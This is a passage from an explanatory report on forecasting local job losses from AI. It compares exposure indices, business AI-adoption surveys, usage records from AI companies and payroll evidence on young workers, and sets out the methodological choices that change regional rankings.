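Step 3 largely determines the size of the forecast. The central forecast moves tasks forward by five units on the curve, but a unit doesn't correspond to any fixed number of years, according to the method note. The published horizon of two to five years is therefore a judgment. If tasks moved forward by three units, a task now at 1% would reach 17%, and at seven units it would reach 92%. A task now at 25% would reach 87% at three units and nearly 100% at seven. The assumed speed thus matters most for work that AI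 barely does today. Digital Planet identifies 33 occupations, with 4.9 million workers, whose projected losses range from under 10% to over 40% depending on how fast adoption is. A place with many of these workers could move a long way up or down the ranking.

Step 5 assumes that employers will respond to AI as they responded to earlier changes in tasks. Nobody can test that assumption yet, and the accounting example showed that employers' response depends on customers as well as tasks.

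Step 6 of the note also appears to contain a mistake. It converts physical activity ratings from a 1-to-5 scale to a 0-to-1 scale by subtracting 1 and dividing by 5, but the correct divisor is 4. If the calculation follows the note, only jobs rated above 4.75 get full protection. Dividing by 4 would give full protection to every job rated above 4, which would lower the projected losses in places with a lot of physical work.

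The Fletcher School's *Fletcher's Digital Planet launches American AI Jobs Risk Index* projects job losses across 784 occupations and 530 metropolitan and nonmetropolitan areas. San Jose has the highest projected loss, 9.9% of jobs, compared with about 6% nationally. Kokomo, Indiana, which had one of the highest shares of automatable work in Brookings' 2019 study, is now among the areas with the lowest projected losses.

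### Regions outside the United States, and two figures for London

The OECD's *Job Creation and Local Economic Development 2024* applied the 2023 task labels to regions in 36 mostly wealthy countries. It classed workers as exposed if at least 20% of their occupation's tasks were exposed, and highly exposed at 50% or more. It calculated the share of workers in each category twice, first counting only E1 tasks ("now") and then adding E2 tasks, which need extra software ("near future").

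The share of highly exposed workers in the near-future version ranges from 16% in Guerrero, Mexico, to 77% in Greater London. Within a country, the share in the most exposed region averages 14 percentage points more than in the least exposed. Capital regions account for much of that gap. In Colombia, the country with the widest gap, Bogotá's share is more than three times La Guajira's.

Like Sartor and colleagues, the OECD found that regions with a high risk from earlier automation tend to have low exposure to generative AI. Andalusia, Sicily and Central Greece are exceptions that score low on both, so a low risk from one technology doesn't always mean high exposure to the other.

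In April 2026 London's city government published *London's workforce exposure to generative artificial intelligence* (Dwan-O'Reilly, 2026), which estimated that 46% of people working in London, almost 2.4 million, are in exposed occupations, compared with 38% across the UK. The London estimate is much lower than the OECD's 77% for the city, mostly because the two studies define exposure differently. The OECD counts tasks that AI, with additional software, could speed up. The London study uses the International Labour Organization's 2025 scores, which rate how far the AI models of early 2025 could automate each task. It sorts occupations into levels by their average score and how much the scores vary across their tasks.

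Both studies rank London first among UK regions for exposure, though they differ on the amount. In the London study, the South East and the East of England come next. Harm might come first to workers in the highest of that study's four levels, where AI could automate most tasks. Only 6% of London's workers, or 313,000 people, are in this group, and nearly 90% of them have administrative jobs.

### Choices that change the ranking

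A forecaster can produce different rankings from the same set of occupation scores. Suppose there is a third town, Town C, where 60% of jobs are clerical and 40% are in care. Software jobs pay $130,000 a year, clerical and machine jobs $45,000, and care jobs $35,000. Town A has 50,000 jobs, Town B has 400,000 and Town C has 20,000.

| Measure of exposure to language models | Town A | Town B | Town C | Highest |
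|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.50 | C |
| Share of jobs scoring above 0.5 | 50% | 17% | 60% | C |
| Share of jobs scoring above 0.75 | 20% | 2% | 0% | A |
| Average score, weighted by pay | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.53 | A |
| Number of jobs scoring above 0.5 | 25,000 | 68,000 | 12,000 | B |

Each town comes first on at least one measure.

An average treats ten jobs with a score of 0.1 as equal to one job with a score of 1. A threshold counts them differently, which is useful if employers cut a position only once AI can do most of it. But a tiny difference in score can then move a whole occupation across the line. Clerical work scores 0.7 in the example, so raising the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.75 takes Town C from 60% to zero. A large occupation with a score near the cutoff can also shift a real city's result. The OECD's totals depend heavily on the cutoff too. At the 20% cutoff,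 26% of workers are exposed "now", but only 1% are at the 50% cutoff. In the near-future version, the shares are 70% and 39%. A forecaster using a threshold should therefore list the largest occupations just above and below it.

People may work far from where they live. Social Explorer (2026), a company that maps demographic data, calculates its index by workplace and by residence, with 100 as the national norm. Among large counties, San Francisco ranks first by workplace, at 121.6. Arlington, Virginia, ranks first by residence, at 151.3, because many of its professionals commute to Washington. Manhattan ranks third by workplace, while the neighboring Bronx is near the bottom by residence. Merced County, in California's farming region, scores 95.2 by workplace and 75.0 by residence.

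Scores by residence seem to vary more than scores by workplace, probably because neighborhoods tend to divide by income, while an office tower employs both lawyers and cleaners. Workplace scores are better for forecasting where employers will cut jobs, and residence scores are better for forecasting where unemployment claims will rise and shops will lose customers. Using whole commuting zones removes much of the difference, because most people live and work in the same zone. It also avoids the random variation that Social Explorer warns about in very small areas.

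Weighting occupation scores by pay gives more weight to places with highly paid workers. *The Iceberg Index* (Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) measures the share of total wages paid for skills that AI tools can perform. Computing and technology work alone comes to 2.2% of US wages, about $211 billion. Adding administrative, financial and professional work brings the total to 11.7%, or $1.2 trillion. The technology share is concentrated in coastal hubs, but the larger total is spread across every state because offices everywhere employ people in administration and finance.

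Bhaskar Chakravorti, who chairs Digital Planet, told Fortune (2026) that 14 knowledge-based metropolitan areas face 3.6 times the job loss of traditional manufacturing areas and over five times the income loss. A map of income losses therefore shows a wider gap between these places than a map of job losses. The income map is probably the better guide for a city that depends on income tax, but it gives less weight to low-paid clerks, who often have less to fall back on.

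Digital Planet's comparison of income and job losses values each lost job at the occupation's median wage but divides by total income calculated from mean wages, which are usually higher. Even if every occupation in an industry lost the same percentage of its jobs, the percentage loss of income would therefore come out smaller than the percentage loss of jobs. In finance and insurance, the ratio of income loss to job loss is 0.89, which Digital Planet reads as a sign that losses there fall on lower-paid workers. Some of that result may come from mixing median and mean wages.

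The ranking of places also depends on whether job losses are measured as a percentage or as a number. Digital Planet's list by percentage starts with San Jose, Washington, Durham and San Francisco, while New York and Los Angeles lead by number of jobs lost. New York could lose more than 600,000 of its approximately 9 million jobs, but that is only about 7%, well below San Jose's percentage. Among states, Massachusetts and Virginia are near the top by percentage, while California, Texas, New York, Florida and Illinois together account for four in ten lost jobs. In London, Dwan-O'Reilly found most of the exposed jobs in or near the central business district, although exposure rates are much the same across the rest of the city.

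A national agency deciding how many training places to fund in each city needs the number of workers affected there, while a mayor who wants to know whether other local employers could absorb the displaced workers needs the percentage of the city's workforce affected.

County maps add another problem because readers judge importance by area. Sartor and colleagues point out that a map giving every county equal weight shows land more than workers, and that a single industry can determine the score of a thinly populated county. They therefore drew a second map with one dot for every 250,000 workers, which gives Wyoming one dot and Texas 34.

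### The assumption that a job is the same everywhere

All these maps give an occupation the same score in every place. A clerk in a small-town insurance office, who also answers the door and knows the customers, gets the same score as a clerk who processes claims all day at a company's headquarters. O*NET can't show the difference because it has only one national description of each occupation, based on surveys in which about 39 people per occupation answer each question.

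Atalay, Sotelo and Tannenbaum (2024), in *The Geography of Job Tasks*, measured how much work within the same occupation differs between places. They sorted over six million online job advertisements from 2012 to 2017 by commuting zone and counted words and phrases that describe tasks, such as "managing projects". Between 10% and 50% of the difference in tasks and technology between large and small commuting zones was within occupations. The standard formula captures only the rest, which comes from large and small places having different mixes of occupations.

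The formula captures most of the difference between large and small places in analytical work, but only about half of the difference in routine manual work. Jobs in the largest commuting zones involve more analysis, and about 16% of that difference remains when Atalay and colleagues compare jobs in the same detailed occupation. The share that remains is 26% for interactive work and 53% for routine manual work, which is more common in small places.

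It is hard to tell whether existing maps make the gap between cities and small towns too narrow or too wide. Manual tasks lower a job's exposure to language models, so small-town jobs may be less exposed than their national scores suggest. City jobs require more computer skills, which probably raises their exposure. But they also involve more dealing with people, which AI may be worse at.

Atalay and colleagues also found that workers in larger places are more specialized, so they have fewer other tasks to turn to when AI automates one. For example, a tool that reconciles accounts would save a small-town bookkeeper an afternoon a week, but it could eliminate the job of someone in a big city who only reconciles accounts.

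In the two-town example, if clerks in Town B spend so much time at the counter that their true score is 0.45, a rough correction lowers the town's exposure from 0.25 to 0.21. A forecaster could estimate such local scores from job advertisements, though the estimates would be unreliable in places with few advertisements. The London study notes a related weakness in its scores, which don't distinguish between junior and senior people in the same occupation, and a financial center may have an unusual number of either.

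### How far apart places really are

Averages over whole local economies are much closer together than the occupation scores behind them. The gap between two places can't exceed the share of workers in one who would have to change occupation to match the other's job mix, multiplied by the difference between the highest and lowest occupation scores. In the example, 33% of workers would have to switch and the scores range from 0.1 to 0.8, so the gap between Towns A and B can be at most 0.33 × 0.7 = 0.23. The actual gap is 0.21. Real places tend to have more similar job mixes than these two towns.

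Digital Planet's projected losses vary less between metropolitan areas than between occupations. They reach 57% for writers but no more than 9.9% for any metropolitan area. On Brookings' 2026 map, which draws partly on records of AI use, states range only from about 10% to 17%.

Most metropolitan areas have such similar scores that their ranks mean little. Indeed Hiring Lab's top ten score from 59 down to about 49, and the other 376 fall between roughly 40 and 49, or about 40 areas for every point. If local jobs in one of those areas were two points more exposed than the national scores imply, its rank could change by dozens of places. A map of standardized scores can hide this, because it shows strong colors at both ends of the scale even when the underlying differences are small.

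The top of the ranking is more reliable. San Jose, San Francisco and Washington rank near the top on the Brookings, Indeed and Digital Planet maps, even though the maps use different scores and weights. Small gaps between places can also matter. San Jose's projected loss is about four percentage points above the national figure, which in a metropolitan area with a million jobs would mean about 40,000 more people out of work.

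## Measuring where AI is used

Exposure maps show where AI could do much of the paid work. To judge how soon employers there might need fewer workers, a forecaster also has to know who already uses AI. The two main sources are surveys, in which businesses or workers report their own use, and usage records from AI companies, which sort conversations with their products by task and place. Surveys include people who don't use AI but reveal little about how the rest use it. Usage records are much more detailed, but each company's records cover only its own customers.

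### The Census Bureau's survey of businesses

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, calls the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey the best source on how many businesses use AI. The Bureau divides a sample of 1.2 million businesses into six groups of 200,000 and contacts one group every two weeks, so it reaches each business every 12 weeks. The sample changes each year. In late 2025, about 20,000 businesses answered each round. Businesses report whether they used AI in the last two weeks and whether they expect to use it in the next six months.

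The share of U.S. businesses using AI rose from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in the two weeks to October 4, 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a table of U.S. Census Bureau figures by the consultancy Kent Applied. The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives early May rates of 39.7% in the information sector, 33.9% in finance and insurance, and about 14% in retail, compared with 19.8% nationally. Only 8% of hotels and restaurants used AI at the end of 2025.

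The Bureau also publishes estimates for each state and for the 25 most populous metropolitan areas. *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* (Garcia Luna, 2026), by the Minneapolis Fed's director of regional outreach, reports AI adoption of 20% in Minnesota and an average of 18% across Minnesota, Montana and the Dakotas. That average weights each state equally, although Minnesota has far more businesses than the others.

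Gaps this small may be due to chance. A state with 2% of the country's businesses would supply about 400 of the 20,000 responses. If 20% of those businesses used AI, the margin of error from sampling alone would be about four percentage points. Averaging six surveys, enough to cover every group once, would reduce it to under two points. A forecaster can therefore use the survey to separate leading states from lagging ones, but not to rank those in the middle.

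Smaller areas have no estimate of their own. Weighting national sector rates by local employment would provide one, but this assumes that a bank in Toledo is as likely to use AI as a bank in New York.

### Two changes of wording

Until November 2025 the Bureau asked businesses whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". Tabarrok (2026) recounts in *AI and Employment* that the share answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. The Bureau then changed the wording to "in any of its business functions", so a restaurant that used a chatbot only to write advertisements would now count. The reported rate jumped to about 18%, and Garcia Luna puts it at roughly 20% in the first months of 2026. This jump came mostly from the new question, so a chart that joins the two series would exaggerate the growth in adoption.

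The change in wording affected industries differently, so doubling the old figures wouldn't make them comparable with the new ones. Allen calculates that the rate rose by 10.6 percentage points in professional services, an increase of 47%, and by 7.5 points in manufacturing, an increase of 159%. These figures imply that professional firms were nearly five times as likely as manufacturers to report AI use under the old wording, but less than three times as likely under the new one. Someone comparing a factory town's figures for 2025 and 2026 could easily mistake the change of wording for a sudden increase in automation.

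The question changed again on October 19, 2026. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, the programmer Willison (2026) describes how an executive order led the Bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence or SI". The question still gives the old name in brackets, but its examples of use are different. National AI use was 24.6% in the last survey before the change, then 24.2% and 25.0% in the next two.

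The effect looks small, but International Business Times UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that a growing share of businesses can't say whether they use the technology. If some of them would have answered yes to the old question, the new rate is slightly too low. In health care and social assistance, the rate fell from 27.6% to 24.6% after the change, though it had risen by almost as much two weeks earlier. Forecasters should treat the figures from October 2026 as a new series until enough surveys are available to tell the effect of the wording from ordinary variation.

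### Rates per firm and rates per worker

A rate per firm counts a two-person design studio the same as a hospital chain. Large firms are few, but they employ most workers and use AI more. The table combines Allen's figures on firm size with Willison's averages of the six surveys through October 4, 2026. The rate for the smallest size class is a simple average of four narrower classes, whose rates range from 21.1% to 23.8%.

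| Employees | Share of firms | Share of employment | Share of firms using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 49 | 95.0% | 26.6% | 22.6% |
| 50 to 99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 27.9% |
| 100 to 249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 40.7% |

Weighting the last column by the number of firms gives 23%, while weighting the same answers by employment gives 34%. *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*, an article on the AI-assisted news site The Culled Criterion, reports a similar gap in the Bureau's own research for the previous winter, 18% against 32%.

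The employment-weighted figure is the share of workers whose employer uses AI somewhere in the business, whether or not they use it themselves. To measure workers' own use, researchers survey them directly. In the Real-Time Population Survey, which gets 5,000 to 6,000 responses each quarter, 41% of workers said in November 2025 that they used generative AI for their job, but only 12% had used it daily in the previous week. Workers also report use that their employers may not know about. In hotels and restaurants, 21% of workers said they used it, compared with 8% of firms in the Census survey.

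The highest estimate comes from the Atlanta Fed's survey of about 1,000 business executives, in which firms that use AI employ 78% of the labor force. Allen attributes the differences between surveys mainly to whom they sample and whether they count firms or workers. That can't explain the whole gap, since the Census figure is still only 32% when weighted by employment. The wording of the questions probably matters a lot too. The executives choose from a list of seven technologies, including robotics and machine learning for data processing, while the Census Bureau asks only about the last two weeks. Executives may also feel some pressure to say they use AI.

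AI adoption can be high even when use is very light. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. For forecasts of job losses, the employment-weighted adoption rate, which gives firms with more employees more weight, is probably the most useful of these figures, because employers decide how many people to hire. Comparisons between places need the same survey and wording.

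### Claude use by state

Anthropic publishes the most detailed records of use by place. Its usage index compares a state's use of Claude with the size of its working-age population:

usage index = state's share of Claude use ÷ state's share of working-age people

A state with 3% of US use and 2% of the working-age population would score 1.5. Anthropic published its first state figures in September 2025. The District of Columbia scored highest at 3.82, followed by Utah at 3.78, then California and New York. Anthropic found that use matched local economies, with a lot of document editing in the District and twice the national rate of tourism-related requests in Hawaii.

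States then began to converge. In January, Anthropic (2026) reported that the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when every state has the same use per person, had fallen from 0.37 in August 2025 to 0.32 in November. To estimate how long equal use would take, its economists fitted this equation:

ln(index now) = α + β × ln(index three months earlier)

With α close to zero, a β below 1 means every state is moving toward an index of 1. The simplest estimate of β was 0.77. At that rate, a state starting at 3.82 would fall to 2.8 after three months and to 1.2 after two years.

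However, random error can produce the same pattern. A state that scores too high by chance in August will usually score lower in November even if nothing has changed. To reduce this problem, the economists replaced each state's August score with a prediction based on its mix of occupations. β then rose to between 0.86 and 0.89. At 0.89, the state starting at 3.82 would still be at 1.7 after two years. The published forecast was for states to reach equal use in two to five years, but one of the two corrected estimates was imprecise enough to be consistent with no convergence.

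Anthropic's next report (2026), using February data, lengthened the forecast for use to even out across states to five to nine years. The top five states' share of population-adjusted use had fallen from 30% in August to 24%, whereas an equal division would give them about 10%. One more quarter of data roughly doubled the estimate, so the exact number of years is not very reliable. If the slower pace is about right, much of the gap between states will remain throughout the two to five years that Digital Planet's job-loss forecast covers.

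The index also repeats much of what an exposure map already shows. The share of a state's workers in computer and mathematical occupations accounts for nearly two-thirds of the variation in the index between states, and any map based on occupations already includes those workers. A forecaster might learn something new from the rest, such as which states' employers are slow to adopt AI, but it also reflects random error and Claude's popularity compared with other products.

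Much of the use is not for work. In November 2025, 46% of conversations on the Claude app were for work, 35% were personal and 19% were for coursework. A state with many students could therefore score high on AI use even if its employers use it little.

The state figures cover only the app. Many businesses instead connect their own software to Claude through a programming interface. Anthropic classed about three-quarters of that traffic as automation in November. On the app, the share was 45%, slightly below the share for complementary use, which Anthropic calls "augmentation". The state index therefore omits the traffic most likely to show tasks moving from employees to AI.

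### Occupation scores from conversations

Researchers also use these records to score occupations, instead of asking experts or AI models what AI could do. For Anthropic's records, a program matches each conversation to the closest task in O*NET, then adds up the tasks in each occupation. Microsoft's AI applicability score rates occupations from 0 to 1 using about 200,000 Copilot conversations from September 2024. The scores show what people ask AI to do, and companies can update them as use changes.

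Matching AI conversations to occupations by task is fairly crude. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) cites research in which more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations were matched to editing written materials, a task that O*NET lists only for occupations employing 1.6% of workers. Because almost everybody edits text at work, this matching makes those occupations appear to use AI far more than they do.

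Yin and Ogut worry most about platform selection, the difference between a product's users and the workforce. Computer and mathematical occupations account for 3.4% of US employment but 32% of conversations on the Claude app and 52% of business traffic. Food preparation workers make up 8.8% of employment and 0.7% of conversations. Anthropic's (2026) survey of Claude users found the same imbalance, with about 30% of respondents in computer and mathematical jobs.

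Across detailed occupations, none of the scores built from Claude or Copilot records has a rank correlation above 0.33 with the occupations' shares of employment. This is good evidence that users don't resemble the workforce, but a low correlation isn't in itself a fault in an exposure score. A sound score could put cooks near the bottom even though there are many of them. It is more worrying that none of the scores has a correlation above 0.41 with the share of people in each occupation who say they use AI at work.

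To correct for platform selection, Yin and Ogut adjusted each score by how overrepresented the occupation was:

corrected score = original score ÷ (share of conversations ÷ share of employment)

An occupation with 6% of conversations and 2% of employment would have its score divided by three. This correction changed the rankings in a composite measure by Massenkoff and McCrory, which combines Claude conversations with the 2023 task ratings from Eloundou and colleagues. Customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers replaced statistical assistants, computer programmers and actuaries among the most exposed occupations. Statistical assistants fell by 340 ranks.

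The correction also weakened the composite's link to expected job growth. Massenkoff and McCrory had compared their scores with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' employment projections for 2024 to 2034. Projected growth was 0.70 percentage points lower in occupations one standard deviation more exposed. With the corrected scores, the difference was 0.38 points, so 45% of the original difference came from who uses Claude. In a separate analysis of whether people had jobs, the same correction removed 93% of the estimated effect for the composite and 42% for Copilot, whose users are more like the workforce.

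The corrected ranking may not be accurate. If a score is an occupation's share of conversations, the correction cancels out that share and leaves only the occupation's share of employment. Office clerks and cashiers may have risen partly because there are so many of them. Yin and Ogut therefore treat the original and corrected slopes as the ends of a range. That range depends on an assumption they can't check, that the mix of tasks people bring to Claude within each occupation biases the result in the same direction as the mix of occupations.

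The correction can reverse a ranking of places. Suppose the correction changes the score for software jobs from 0.9 to 0.6 and the score for clerical jobs from 0.4 to 0.7, with all other jobs at zero. Town A from the earlier example, with 20% of its jobs in software and 30% in clerical work, scores 0.30 before the correction, while Town C, where 60% of jobs are clerical, scores 0.24. After the correction, Town C scores 0.42 and Town A scores 0.33. Maps based on uncorrected records will tend to rank technology centers too high, because programmers are common both in those places and among the users.

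Scores from the same company also change over time. Between Anthropic's first data release and its fifth, 14 months later, 42% of occupations moved to a different quarter of the ranking. Claude Code, a tool for programmers, launched during that period. Yin and Ogut attribute much of the movement to changes in who was using Claude. When an occupation climbs between releases, forecasters should therefore check whether a new product has brought in new users before concluding that the work itself has changed.

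### Demand for AI skills

Job postings provide another local measure of adoption. The Atlanta Fed's *The Geography of AI Demand in the Southeast* (2026) used data from the company Lightcast and counted a posting as AI-related if it mentioned at least one AI skill. In December 2025, 2.93% of postings in Georgia were AI-related, compared with 3% nationally, and the other five southeastern states had lower shares. The Atlanta area had more than four-fifths of Georgia's AI postings, while Florida's were spread over several large metropolitan areas.

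A large city will have many AI postings simply because it has many jobs. The location quotient adjusts for this by dividing the local share of postings that mention AI skills by the national share. Georgia's is 2.93 ÷ 3, or 0.98. Atlanta's is well above 1, and Miami's and Nashville's are just below 1.

The Atlanta Fed also measured how concentrated each area's AI postings are among a few employers, by squaring each employer's share and adding up the results. Four employers with equal shares would give a score of 0.25, and a single employer would give 1. Most areas score low, but smaller ones such as Gainesville, Florida, tend to score higher, so one employer's decision could change the whole local trend there.

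Counts of job postings that ask for AI skills are a poor guide to where AI will replace people. Most of these postings are for computer, engineering and business jobs, and the skills counted include building AI systems as well as using them. The counts also leave out employers that adopt AI without hiring for it. A company that installs software to process invoices and stops replacing clerks who leave might never advertise an AI skill. The measure mainly shows where AI is creating openings. It is useful alongside a measure of exposure, but combining the two into one risk score would be misleading.

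### Using adoption data in a forecast

Adoption data help most with timing. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 20% to 23% of businesses told the Census Bureau that they expected to use AI within six months. By early October, 24.6% were using it. Businesses' plans predicted national adoption half a year ahead reasonably well, though they slightly underestimated it. Forecasters can also use the data to correct exposure maps based on the assumption that everyone adopts AI at the same speed, since restaurants, for example, are far behind banks.

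It is less clear that usage measures improve predictions of which occupations will shrink. As Yin and Ogut note, Massenkoff and McCrory found that their composite measure was related to the government's job projections, while the 2023 task ratings alone were not. But those projections are themselves forecasts, so this only tests whether two forecasts agree.

The result also depends on the source of the usage data. Occupations that score one standard deviation higher on the Copilot measure are projected to grow 1.50 percentage points less over the decade. A score one standard deviation higher corresponds to 1.74 points more projected growth when AI use is measured with ChatGPT user data, and 1.67 points more when it is measured with workers' own reports.

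Heavy use might go with growth for two reasons. Demand may grow enough for local employers to hire, as in the accounting example, and places that start early may get better at using AI. Anthropic found that people who had used Claude for at least six months had a conversation success rate about four percentage points higher than newer users doing the same kinds of tasks. Part of that gap may exist because people who tried Claude and gave up are not in the data.

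So far, businesses report job gains from AI about as often as job losses. Tabarrok reports that in the Census Bureau's survey from November 2025 to February 2026, 2.3% of businesses said AI had increased their employment over the previous six months, 2.0% said it had reduced it, and the rest saw no change. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over three years, while employees expected it to add 0.5%.

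Low AI use can also be a warning of disruption. A town may have little recorded use because its jobs are mostly manual, or because its employers are a few years behind and will adopt better tools all at once. Low use can also follow displacement, since a clerk who has lost a job no longer asks an AI system for help with it. Yin and Ogut therefore argue that usage records capture how AI helps current users better than how it replaces workers.

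AI may also replace workers far from where it is used. Suppose an insurer's engineers in San Jose build a system that processes claims, and the company then closes a claims office in Springfield, Illinois. The adoption appears in San Jose, which may well have gained jobs from the project, while the lost jobs appear only in Springfield's payroll figures. To anticipate the closure, a forecaster would need to know which company owns the office and what its headquarters is automating. Neither the Census survey nor Anthropic's index contains that information.

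## Reading early employment data by occupation and age

Payroll figures would show the lost jobs in Springfield but not what caused them, so economists look for the cause by comparing occupations. If AI is reducing employment, jobs with high exposure scores should have grown more slowly than jobs with low scores since late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. US payroll data show that pattern for workers in their early twenties and barely show it for anyone older. Economists disagree about how much of the pattern is due to AI.

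### Comparing occupations before and after ChatGPT

The basic calculation is called difference-in-differences:

estimated effect = change in exposed occupations − change in less exposed occupations

If employment of bookkeepers falls by 4% while employment of electricians rises by 3%, the estimate is −7 percentage points. The subtraction removes anything that affects both groups equally, such as a national recession. It also assumes that without AI both groups would have changed by the same amount. Researchers can't observe that, but they can check whether employment in the two groups changed at similar rates before ChatGPT. If the gap was already growing, some of the later gap may be a continuation of that pre-trend.

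Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025), in *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*, split US occupations at the median exposure and found that unemployment had risen by 1.2 percentage points more in the more exposed half. But unemployment in the two halves had also moved differently before ChatGPT. So they built a separate comparison for each exposed occupation, weighting the less exposed ones so that their average followed the same path up to November 2022. Measured that way, the change in unemployment was negligible, and weekly earnings in exposed occupations had risen by $89.

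A comparison can pass the pre-trend check and still mislead, because a small, noisy sample may hide a trend that a larger one would reveal. The estimate also measures only how employment in one occupation changes relative to another. If 100 young people who would have become bookkeepers train as electricians instead, bookkeeping loses 100 workers and electrical work gains 100. The comparison counts the same people twice, although total employment hasn't changed.

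### Young workers in the payroll records

The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from ADP, a payroll company whose clients together employ more than 26 million US workers. Its main sample follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. The paper sorts occupations into quintiles by AI exposure, using the GPT-4 version of the 2023 scores from Eloundou and colleagues.

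The data show no widespread job loss. Employment in the sample rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed quintile. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed quintiles and grew by about 10% in the other three. If these young workers' employment had grown as fast in the exposed quintiles as in the others, it would be at 110% of its 2022 level instead of 89%, so it is 19% below where it would have been (89 ÷ 110 = 0.81). By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025.

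Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employment of 35-to-49-year-olds in the two most exposed quintiles grew by about 10%, roughly as much as in other jobs. This makes an industry slump a less likely explanation, because a downturn in software, for instance, should hurt 45-year-old programmers as well as 24-year-old ones. The result for young workers also hardly changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude computer occupations, and it holds under five other exposure measures.

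The decline came from firms hiring fewer newcomers. Since 2022, the rate at which young workers leave or lose their jobs has fallen at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. Base pay has changed little with exposure, although the records omit bonuses and stock, which make up a large part of pay in some exposed occupations.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used records of Claude conversations to distinguish automation from complementary use. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in automation use. Complementary use had no significant effect in that age group and was associated with slightly higher growth (2.4 points) among workers aged 41 to 49. Claude's users are far from typical workers, but that alone can't easily explain the age pattern, because each occupation is given the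 same score for workers of all ages.

One explanation for the age pattern is that AI replaces knowledge learned from books and courses, which is most of what new graduates bring, but helps people who have learned a job by doing it. Occupations that rely heavily on formal knowledge did have slower entry-level growth. But that link is no longer significant when the researchers control for the share of college graduates in each occupation.

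The sample differs from the US economy in ways that could exaggerate the decline. It overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, and because it follows a fixed set of firms, it misses startups. A version that lets firms enter and leave gives similar results, but ADP has few very small clients. If young people are finding the same kinds of work at employers outside the sample, the payroll records show a decline even though the jobs have only moved to other employers.

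A comparison with the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large annual household survey, suggests this could be a serious problem. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed quintile fell behind the least exposed by 13.2 percentage points in the ADP payroll data but by only 2.2 points in the survey, a gap too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 23.1 and 21.3 points. In education, health and public administration, ADP shows a small relative decline, while the survey shows exposed jobs growing 24.5 points faster. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey account for some of the disagreement. A forecaster could fairly apply the ADP result to a city of banks and consultancies, but not to one of hospitals and universities.

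### Whether the decline began before ChatGPT

*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) uses monthly state unemployment insurance records, which sort claimants into 22 broad occupational groups. It compares the number of claimants with the number of jobs to estimate the risk that someone in a given occupation and state is claiming benefits. That risk is usually 20% to 80% lower in occupations exposed to AI than in unexposed ones. The gap began to shrink in early 2022, months before ChatGPT, and disappeared in some quarters from 2023 to 2025. Risk in the most exposed occupations then levelled off, whereas if AI were the cause, we would expect it to keep rising as more firms adopted the technology.

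They also studied 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles and found that graduates from 2021 onward entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes. Those gaps also opened before ChatGPT. Graduates whose courses taught more of the skills that language models have had shorter job searches after ChatGPT, which is hard to explain if AI had made those skills worthless.

The insurance records don't directly test the main payroll finding. Someone who never gets a first job usually can't claim benefits, so a fall in entry-level hiring would hardly show up in them. The LinkedIn evidence is more relevant, and the payroll records support part of it. Among 22-to-25-year-olds, employment in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, because office work survived the pandemic better. This relative employment has since fallen by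 about 30 points, roughly 13 of them by November 2022, when it was back at its 2018–2019 level, and 17 after that.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a correction of the pandemic boom should have stopped once it reached the old level, whereas this decline continued for more than three years. That is a good argument against a simple correction, but the same figures show no break at ChatGPT's release. The rate was roughly 5 points a year both before the release (13 points in about two and a half years) and after it (17 points in the next three and a half years). The payroll series alone can't show whether some force has been acting on young office workers since 2020 or AI became the cause just as the pandemic correction ended.

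The choice of November 2022 as the starting date is questionable. As Frank and colleagues point out, ChatGPT's release made more people aware of language models, but the models were improving steadily before and after it. Employers may also stop hiring because of what they expect AI to do in two years. A test that assumes the effect began all at once in November 2022 will miss one that built up slowly, and may attribute the effects of other events around that time to AI.

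### Interest rates, remote work and education

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT. Higher rates discourage firms from expanding, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues credit *Looking for the Ladder*, by the Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet, with raising this as an alternative explanation. Remote work is another possible explanation. It became common in the same occupations that score high on AI exposure, and it may make employers less willing to train beginners. Lambert and Schindler used online career profiles and job postings and found that remote work explained much of the link between AI exposure and junior hiring.

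Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations by adding each to their regression for workers aged 22 to 25. The table gives the difference in employment growth between the most and least exposed quintiles from November 2022 to June 2026, in percentage points. The first column uses the main sample for this test, firms that ADP has served since 2018.

| Factor allowed for | Firms followed since 2018 | Firms followed since 2021 |
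|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of college graduates | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

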